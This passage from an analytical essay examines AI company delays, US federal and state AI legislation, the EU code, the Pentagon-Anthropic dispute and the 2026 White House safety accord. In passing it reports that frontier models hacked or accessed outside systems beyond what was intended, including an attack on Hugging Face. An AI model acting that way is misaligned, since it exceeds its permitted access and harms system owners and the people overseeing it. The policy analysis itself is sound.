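Anthropic's record on legislation gives the suspicion some support. A draft bill from the company leaked in October 2026. Mowshowitz (2026) argued in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that it would have overridden so much state law that it was not clearly better than passing nothing. A month later, Amodei wrote that a federal law should mainly set a minimum standard, that states should be free to go further in most areas, and that obeying the federal law should not protect AI companies from lawsuits. This later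 position counts against Sacks's charge, because a company trying to capture its regulators would hardly ask for 50 states to add their own rules. It may also show that criticism of the leaked draft changed the company's position.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) doubts that the industry should police itself, even if Amodei is sincere. Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei, its chief executive, proposed slowing down. Anthropic would stay in front if every company slowed by the same amount.

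This objection applies to Amodei's call for everyone to slow down but not to Anthropic's unilateral six-week delay, because that delay reduces the company's lead. If the delay was real, it is better evidence of Anthropic's sincerity than the essay that preceded it.

The timing of the share sale is evidence both for and against a commercial motive for the delay. The delay began in November, the month Anthropic went public, and Amodei described it in his essay 11 days after trading started. A company interested only in its share price would not have delayed its next product that month. But a company that warns about danger also tells investors how powerful its technology is. 财联社 drily described OpenAI's August announcement as the latest fashion in showing off what a frontier model can do. Anthropic's shares recovered strongly after their early fall, so investors did not seem to mind the delay.

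OpenAI postponed its own public offering beyond 2026, saying that it was continuing its safety efforts, but its financial position might have been reason enough to wait. 刘 reports that its revenue grew by 18% between the first and second quarters, to $6.7 billion, while its operating loss rose from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion. Anthropic took in more than $11.5 billion in the second quarter, and some of OpenAI's investors were disappointed.

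OpenAI was also short of computing power. In September it temporarily stopped accepting new customers for its $200-a-month ChatGPT plan because demand for Astra was so high, Siddiqui reports. OpenAI could use at least some of the chips freed by a training pause to serve customers, so it gave up less by pausing than it would have when demand was lower, which makes the pause a weaker sign of caution. The shortage did not necessarily cause the pause, which began a month before OpenAI stopped accepting those customers and followed a serious security failure.

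Both companies also had political reasons to speak. The September statements came seven weeks before the midterm elections, while President Trump was still resisting a slowdown. The day before AI executives were due to meet Trump, OpenAI announced that it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra. By 30 November the balance of power in Washington was about to shift, and calls for restrictions on AI were growing, according to Lotz. Companies that expect regulation have an interest in helping to write it. One sceptical reader of StanislavKrym's post noticed that Anthropic's six weeks would end at about the time the new Congress took office.

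The companies could have had any of these motives and still been sincerely concerned. Their actions fit their stated reasons fairly well, because they delayed the kinds of work that had gone wrong or that they said they could not yet secure. But those actions don't show that the companies were willing to give up much.

### What continued during the autumn

OpenAI cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, but by early December it had released GPT-6.2 Astra, its best public model at the time. The cancellation had a real benefit, because it kept a model that had failed its tests away from customers, but it did not take OpenAI out of the race for long.

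Research also continued. METR found in November that AI time horizons were still doubling about every 3.6 months, though a delay in training would take some time to affect publicly available models. Anthropic published its attack on post-quantum encryption the same day Amodei announced the pretraining delay, and released its joint statement with OpenAI five days later. Both companies already had systems more capable than the ones they sold, and could keep using those systems while delaying the next generation.

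OpenAI published its own proposals, *People must remain in control of the future*, on 30 November, hours after Amodei's second essay. In it, Altman and Brockman proposed limits on how capable superintelligence should become relative to people, along with shared safety standards. They also called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". The limits would apply to systems more capable than any that exist, so agreeing to them today means giving up very little.

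Amodei believes a careful company can get its rivals to follow its example, in what he calls a race to the top. In his second essay, he says that when a recruit joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. Once a few recruits have done so, he says, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He admits that this works best when Anthropic is ahead, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

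Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, answers that Anthropic is running two races, one towards better safety practices and one towards superintelligence, and drawing others into both. He believes Anthropic's practices are nowhere near good enough, which would make this a bad bargain. He also points out that, by Amodei's account, a company can still lead on safety from second place. A company that accepted this could delay a model by more than six weeks without losing its influence.

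### Google, Meta, SpaceX and the Chinese developers

Lotz's account of the delays names only OpenAI and Anthropic. Musk and Hassabis had endorsed Amodei's essay, and a delay at SpaceX or Google would have been an easy way to show they meant it. Meta had less to prove, since Mark Zuckerberg was not among the three chief executives who endorsed the essay on the first day. Silence from SpaceX, Google and Meta is weak evidence that they did not slow down, because a company can delay a training run without telling anyone.

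Chinese developers kept releasing strong models, including Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Moonshot has fewer chips than its American rivals and is behind them, so it gains little by waiting unless they offer it something in return.

The record from August to early December fits neither payoff table neatly. OpenAI slowed down without an agreement, while Anthropic was ahead of it and still releasing models. A developer that always preferred racing would not have slowed down then, and neither would one that slowed only when its rivals did. The most likely explanation is that the attack on Hugging Face changed OpenAI's payoffs by making it dangerous for OpenAI itself to keep training models it could not contain, whatever other developers did.

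Karnofsky underestimated how readily two leading companies would accept short delays unilaterally. His broader claim has held up better, since no developer has yet slowed down enough to lose its competitive position. Anthropic's delay is a new test of how OpenAI behaves when its main competitor waits. But on 5 December the delay was only a few weeks old, and a rival's decision to speed up or hold back in response would not show in its releases until 2027.

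## How governments changed course

Anthropic could end its six-week delay at any time, and OpenAI alone decided that GPT-6.1 Astra was not fit to release. Karnofsky hoped governments would eventually take over such decisions, by turning company promises first into regulation and then into treaties and worldwide monitoring.

California, New York and the European Union have turned parts of the companies' safety frameworks into law. No comparable treaty followed, and the American federal government mostly moved in the opposite direction. In 2023 it required developers to report their largest training runs, but it cancelled that requirement in 2025 and by December 2026 was relying mainly on a one-page set of promises.

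### The 2023 executive order and its repeal

In July 2023 the Biden White House persuaded seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, to promise that outside experts would help test their models before release. Three months later Biden made part of this compulsory. *Executive Order 14110* (2023) used a Cold War law on industrial production to make developers report to the government on any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, which was more than any developer was known to have used. The reports had to cover the model's training, the protection of its weights and its safety test results. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to disclose them to the government.

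The order's reporting requirement is the closest the US government has come to the monitoring Karnofsky described, and it turned a promise into a legal duty in only three months. But the order gave the government no power to stop a model, and any later president could cancel it. Donald Trump did so on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, as the Republican platform had promised. The repeal resulted from the election rather than from new evidence that the reports were unnecessary.

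Trump's next orders dealt with AI education, cybersecurity and technology exports, according to *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray. The White House published its AI Action Plan in July 2025. The plan came from an order Trump signed in his first week in office, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #60*. It mainly aimed to speed up American AI by removing rules and building data centres, but it still included some testing, directing officials to check frontier models for national security risks.

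Britain and the United States kept their AI testing bodies but renamed them. Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and in June the American AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI went on evaluating models, including DeepSeek's, though many people had expected it to switch from safety to promoting the industry.

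### Attempts to override state laws

Without a federal AI law, states could write their own, and opponents of regulation in Washington tried to stop them. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws as part of a budget bill. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban, after some Republicans objected that it would undo state protections for children and artists. In December Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but such an order cannot repeal them.

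A later House bill paired a light federal framework with a three-year ban on conflicting state laws. It also stalled, according to Enterprise DNA, a training company. Supporters of these proposals usually cited rivalry with China, but that argument did not persuade Congress to give up the state laws with little to replace them.

### State laws and the European code

California's legislature tried the strictest approach first. It passed the bill SB 1047 in August 2024 after objections from OpenAI and Anthropic, TechYes reported. By then, however, Anthropic had told Governor Gavin Newsom that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Newsom vetoed the bill in September, arguing that it singled out the largest models when smaller ones could be just as dangerous, and asked a group of experts for advice. The experts favoured transparency in their report, and a year after the veto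 Newsom signed SB 53, which largely followed their advice. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025.

| Measure | Main requirements | If safeguards are missing | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Safety plan, ability to shut a model down, yearly outside audits | No release if the model poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Lawsuits by the attorney general |
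| SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report serious incidents; protect whistleblowers | No automatic pause | Up to $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act | Similar to SB 53, with incident reports within 72 hours | No automatic pause | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Assess and reduce severe risks; arrange outside evaluations; report incidents | Companies that sign the code promise not to proceed unless they judge the risks acceptable | Up to 3% of worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

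California's SB 53 is the clearest case of company practice becoming law. A large developer must publish a framework explaining its capability thresholds, its safeguards, how it protects model weights, how it uses outside evaluators and who makes the decisions. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were already publishing much of this. The law also requires developers to follow their frameworks and report serious incidents, normally within 15 days. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally, which most companies had not promised in their frameworks.

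The law also influences the companies. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. OpenAI's second framework, from May 2026, has nearly the same thresholds.

SB 53 lets a company lower its own standard as long as it publishes and explains the change. The law had been in force for less than two months when Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, and it did not require Anthropic to keep that commitment. Anthropic also maintains a separate document for its legal obligations, the Frontier Compliance Framework, so it can revise its better-known policy without necessarily changing what regulators hold it to.

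None of the enacted rules makes a company pause automatically when its safeguards are not ready. SB 1047 came closer, because it would have barred the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk. New York's legislature first passed the RAISE Act with a similar ban, but Governor Hochul negotiated a version without it that was more like California's enacted law. Lawmakers wrote the companies' reports and procedures into law but left out the promise to pause, which was the most expensive commitment in the early frameworks.

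The European rules are stricter. A company that signs the EU's code of practice promises not to continue developing or releasing a model unless it judges the severe risks acceptable, though it sets the criteria itself. The European Commission can also order a company to restrict or withdraw a model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Meta must still comply with the underlying law, but it can choose another way to do so.

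The penalties differ greatly. Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 averaged about $126 million a day, so a $1 million fine would equal about 11 minutes of revenue. At the same rate, a fine of 3% of a year's revenue would be nearly $1.4 billion. The American laws therefore depend much more on bad publicity and the threat of lawsuits.

The Commission gained its powers to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 it had proposed postponing the Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring and medical devices, from August 2026 to as late as August 2028. Companies and several governments had complained about the cost and about missing technical standards. The postponement shows that the EU was also worried about competitiveness, but the postponed rules mostly cover how customers use AI, and the rules for frontier developers took effect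 on time.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In early 2026 the Pentagon punished Anthropic for refusing to let the military use Claude in fully autonomous lethal weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon wanted to use the model for any lawful purpose. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a "supply chain risk", a label the government had previously used only for organisations tied to foreign adversaries. The designation threatened to exclude Anthropic from all defence work.

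The case shows how hard it is for a cautious company to maintain such limits alone. OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours, saying it contained similar limits. By May the Pentagon had deals with eight leading AI companies to use their systems on classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). The contracts are not fully public, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI's limits are as firm as it says. If they are, Anthropic's refusal may have helped to make such limits normal; if they are weaker, the Pentagon simply found a more accommodating supplier.

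On 27 August a federal judge, Rita Lin, ruled that the designation was unlawful retaliation against Anthropic for defending its limits, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker's *The White House's Gold Eagle Initiative Scales Back* (2026). She also found that the Pentagon had misread the law and skipped required procedures. She suspended her ruling for seven days to let the government appeal. A related lawsuit was still pending in Washington.

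The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was about how people use AI, not misalignment, so it is weak evidence of whether the government took Karnofsky's main worry seriously. It is relevant to his expectation that company promises would be hard to break. In February 2025, a year before the dispute, Google dropped the promise about weapons that he had used as his example. The court protected a company's right to set limits, but it could not make the Pentagon buy from that company or make rivals adopt the same limits.

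### How Mythos revived federal testing

Federal policy turned back towards safety a few weeks after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. On 5 May 2026 CAISI published agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, and said it had renegotiated its existing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change from a policy of rapid innovation without guardrails. Officials remained wary of Anthropic. Collin Burns, who used to work there, was CAISI's director for four days before the administration reportedly pushed him out.

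On 2 June Trump signed an order creating a voluntary review of the most capable models. The lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) compares it with a draft he rejected in May. The draft gave the government up to 90 days with a model before the developer shared it with other trusted partners. Some people in the industry wanted 14 days, and the signed order allows up to 30. This is good evidence that companies weakened the order, although not by as much as some wanted.

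Ninety days would have been longer than the average gap between OpenAI's releases that year. Thirty days is longer than any outside testing period that companies disclosed between 2024 and early 2026. A full review could therefore have been an improvement, but developers did not have to take part.

Biden's order required companies to give the government information and test results, but not the model itself before release. Trump's later order allowed the government to examine the model if the company agreed. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* nonetheless describes the new review as closely resembling the Biden requirement that Trump had revoked.

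The details are hard to judge because the administration kept the review framework secret. It discussed the framework with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia on 4 August but had no plan to publish it, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026). The White House later said it had finished the framework on time, but did not reveal its contents or who would do the reviewing. *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), organised by the advocacy group ARI, praised the administration's aims but asked the president to publish the framework. Some secrecy about hacking tests is sensible, but if the rules are also secret, outsiders cannot know whether a company has followed them.

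The government was also willing to compel developers, as its export-control directive against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 showed. The National (2026) observed that the White House had not hesitated to regulate Anthropic, despite its talk of deregulation. The government could stop a model without a special AI law, which gave it part of the power Karnofsky wanted. But it had published no standard for when to use that power, and a developer already in dispute with the administration had reason to fear unequal treatment.

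### The White House accord

When the chief executives called for slower development in September, Trump at first resisted a slowdown and pushed back on calls for new safety rules. On 29 September he invited the industry's leaders to the White House, where he and representatives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's new name for all AI).

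The accord asks each company for four layers of control (described in Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). In December the White House published dates for these layers (listed in Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

| Layer | Who does the checking | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Controls on models' capabilities and alignment, during both training and deployment | The company | Roadmap by 31 December 2026; minimum standards by 31 January 2027 |
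| A team to check that the controls work and that staff fix problems | Company employees | 31 December 2026 |
| An external auditor or evaluator | An organisation hired by the company | Hired by 31 December 2026; no date for finishing its work |
| Oversight by an independent committee of the board | Company directors | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 |

The accord clearly responds to the incidents of that summer. It says companies should make sure their models do not hack or access computer systems in unintended ways, and Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed cases of roughly this kind. The accord, which Trump signed, also covers alignment during training, whereas the June order had dealt mainly with access to finished models.

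Nobody outside the companies has the power to enforce Trump's voluntary AI safety accord. Each company chooses its auditor, and the accord doesn't specify what the auditor must be allowed to see or whether the public will learn the results. The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) points out that the accord sets no consequences for a company that ignores it. Trump called it "morally binding." When a reporter asked why anyone should trust the companies to regulate themselves, he answered that their leaders were outstanding people.

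That answer looked weak the same afternoon, when the New York Times reported that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before its models began hacking outside systems, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). An internal team that reports to such executives would need a board committee willing to overrule them.

A White House task force chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, follows up on the promises. It adopted a charter in October, according to *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). The task force met the six companies on 3 December to agree the dates. The companies agreed to hire an auditor by the end of the year but will only "aim" to have a board committee meet by the end of January, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters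 report carried by The Jerusalem Post.

OpenAI and Anthropic were already doing much of this. OpenAI had an internal advisory group and a board committee on safety, and Anthropic had worked with METR. The accord could matter more for companies that had done less, because a public deadline makes inaction visible. As of 5 December, no deadline had passed. Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility.

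The agreement says it may make sense to turn its steps into laws or regulations over time. A federal order came three months after the voluntary testing promises of July 2023. This time Trump told the companies to police themselves, so there is less reason to expect a similar order.

### Bills in Congress

Members of both parties had been calling for binding rules for weeks. In mid-September, senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, pressed for a vote on their AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Other Senate negotiators were drafting a law that would give AI companies a legal duty of care and let the government block unsafe models, but would also override state laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). By the end of the month, the bipartisan talks had stalled (Everett and Gold,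 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

On the day of the accord, Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, asked the Senate to pass a bill creating an AI Safety Board within the Commerce Department. The board would set enforceable standards, and developers would have to give it access to new models at least 45 days before release. They would also have to report incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if national security was in immediate danger. Warner used a procedure that a single senator can block, and Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, blocked it.

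Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) gives Cruz's reasons. He thought the bill gave the board and the department too much authority, and he wanted a role for independent judges. He also wanted a federal law to deal with the "patchwork" of state laws, and he described AI as a race with China. Cruz said he shared the concerns about safety and was working on his own bill on catastrophic risk. His worry about concentrated authority has some basis, because an official who can block a model can also use that power against a company the government dislikes. The Pentagon had just been found to have used a different power in that way.

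Another bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, was a direct response to the hacking incidents. Introduced in the House by a Democrat and a Republican, it would require companies to be able to shut down their models and let the homeland security secretary fine them up to $20 million a day for ignoring an emergency order. The maximum fine is about a sixth of Anthropic's daily revenue in the spring of 2026, so it would be much harder to ignore than California's fines. None of these bills had become law by early December.

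### Summits without a treaty

International policy changed tone before American policy did. At Bletchley Park in November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration recognising that AI could cause catastrophic harm. At the Paris summit in February 2025, Vice President J.D. Vance tried to move the conversation, in Michael Kratsios's later words, "from safety to opportunity" (*Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, 2026). The United States and Britain declined to sign the Paris statement.

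A year later, in New Delhi, the American delegation's message included the "rejection of global governance", according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). The summit's declaration still mentioned security but emphasised voluntary, industry-led measures. MeriTalk notes that this matched the Trump administration's position.

The incidents of 2026 changed international policy less than they changed policy in Washington. On 28 August Andrew Bailey, who chairs a body that coordinates financial regulators, warned the G20 countries that many of them had no procedures for releasing advanced AI, and called for coordinated action. Within a week, G20 ministers meeting in North Carolina unanimously endorsed American principles under which governments should regulate only what existing laws can't cover. Their joint statement, *The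 AI Prosperity Compact* (2026), opens with the gains AI could bring to productivity and industry.

China has been more willing than the United States to support international institutions. It signed the Bletchley and Paris declarations, and in July 2025 it proposed a world AI cooperation organisation based in Shanghai. At home, it requires companies to register and assess many public AI services before launch. These rules give the state a lot of control, but officials designed them largely to police content, and registering a chatbot doesn't show whether its model is misaligned. China's support for cooperation could be partly tactical, since a country that is behind benefits from rules that restrain the leader.

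The Council of Europe opened a treaty on AI and human rights for signature in 2024, but no treaty limits the development of dangerous AI or lets inspectors into another country's data centres. The United Nations set up a scientific panel on AI in 2025, which can assess evidence but not inspect companies. American intelligence agencies watch Chinese developers, as their September accusations about distillation showed, but the agencies publicly described only the copying of American models, not a search for misaligned ones. Karnofsky's last step, in which governments find and stop dangerous projects worldwide, has barely begun.

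### What moved governments

The influence of cautious companies is easiest to see in the text of California's SB 53, which requires documents that hardly existed before Anthropic and METR promoted them. Anthropic says the principles behind its policy and similar ones helped to inform SB 53, the RAISE Act and the European code. Anthropic also endorsed SB 53 shortly before Newsom signed it, when much of the industry preferred a single federal standard. But Newsom's own experts had already recommended a similar law, so the endorsement may not have changed his decision.

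Companies spent heavily on both sides. A political fund backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman started in 2025 with more than $100 million to oppose strict AI rules. Anthropic gave $20 million to a group on the other side in February 2026. The claim that the industry simply bought the rules it wanted is hard to reconcile with the 99 to 1 defeat of the ban on state laws. It is also unclear why Anthropic, if it deserves credit, needed to spend so much to be heard.

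Anthropic probably had its largest effect on the federal government through Mythos Preview. Officials who had shown little interest in safety frameworks began testing more models once a model could break into important software. An outside group could only have warned them about such a model, because it would have had none to show them. This fits Karnofsky's belief that frontier developers are well placed to demonstrate danger, although OpenAI's GPT-5.5 would probably have caused the same alarm within weeks.

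The accord is harder to connect to Anthropic. Seventeen days before the signing, Amodei had called for outside evaluators with employee-level access, and the accord asks for outside auditors. But SB 1047 had included audits two years earlier, and other state and federal drafts contained similar ideas. The accord also leaves out the employee-level access that made Amodei's proposal unusual. The hacking incidents better explain its timing, together with growing concern among voters and midterm elections that were five weeks away.

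Those hacks resulted partly from the cautious companies' own failures. Lawmakers who cited the hacks in support of tougher rules were responding to these failures at least as much as to the companies' advice.
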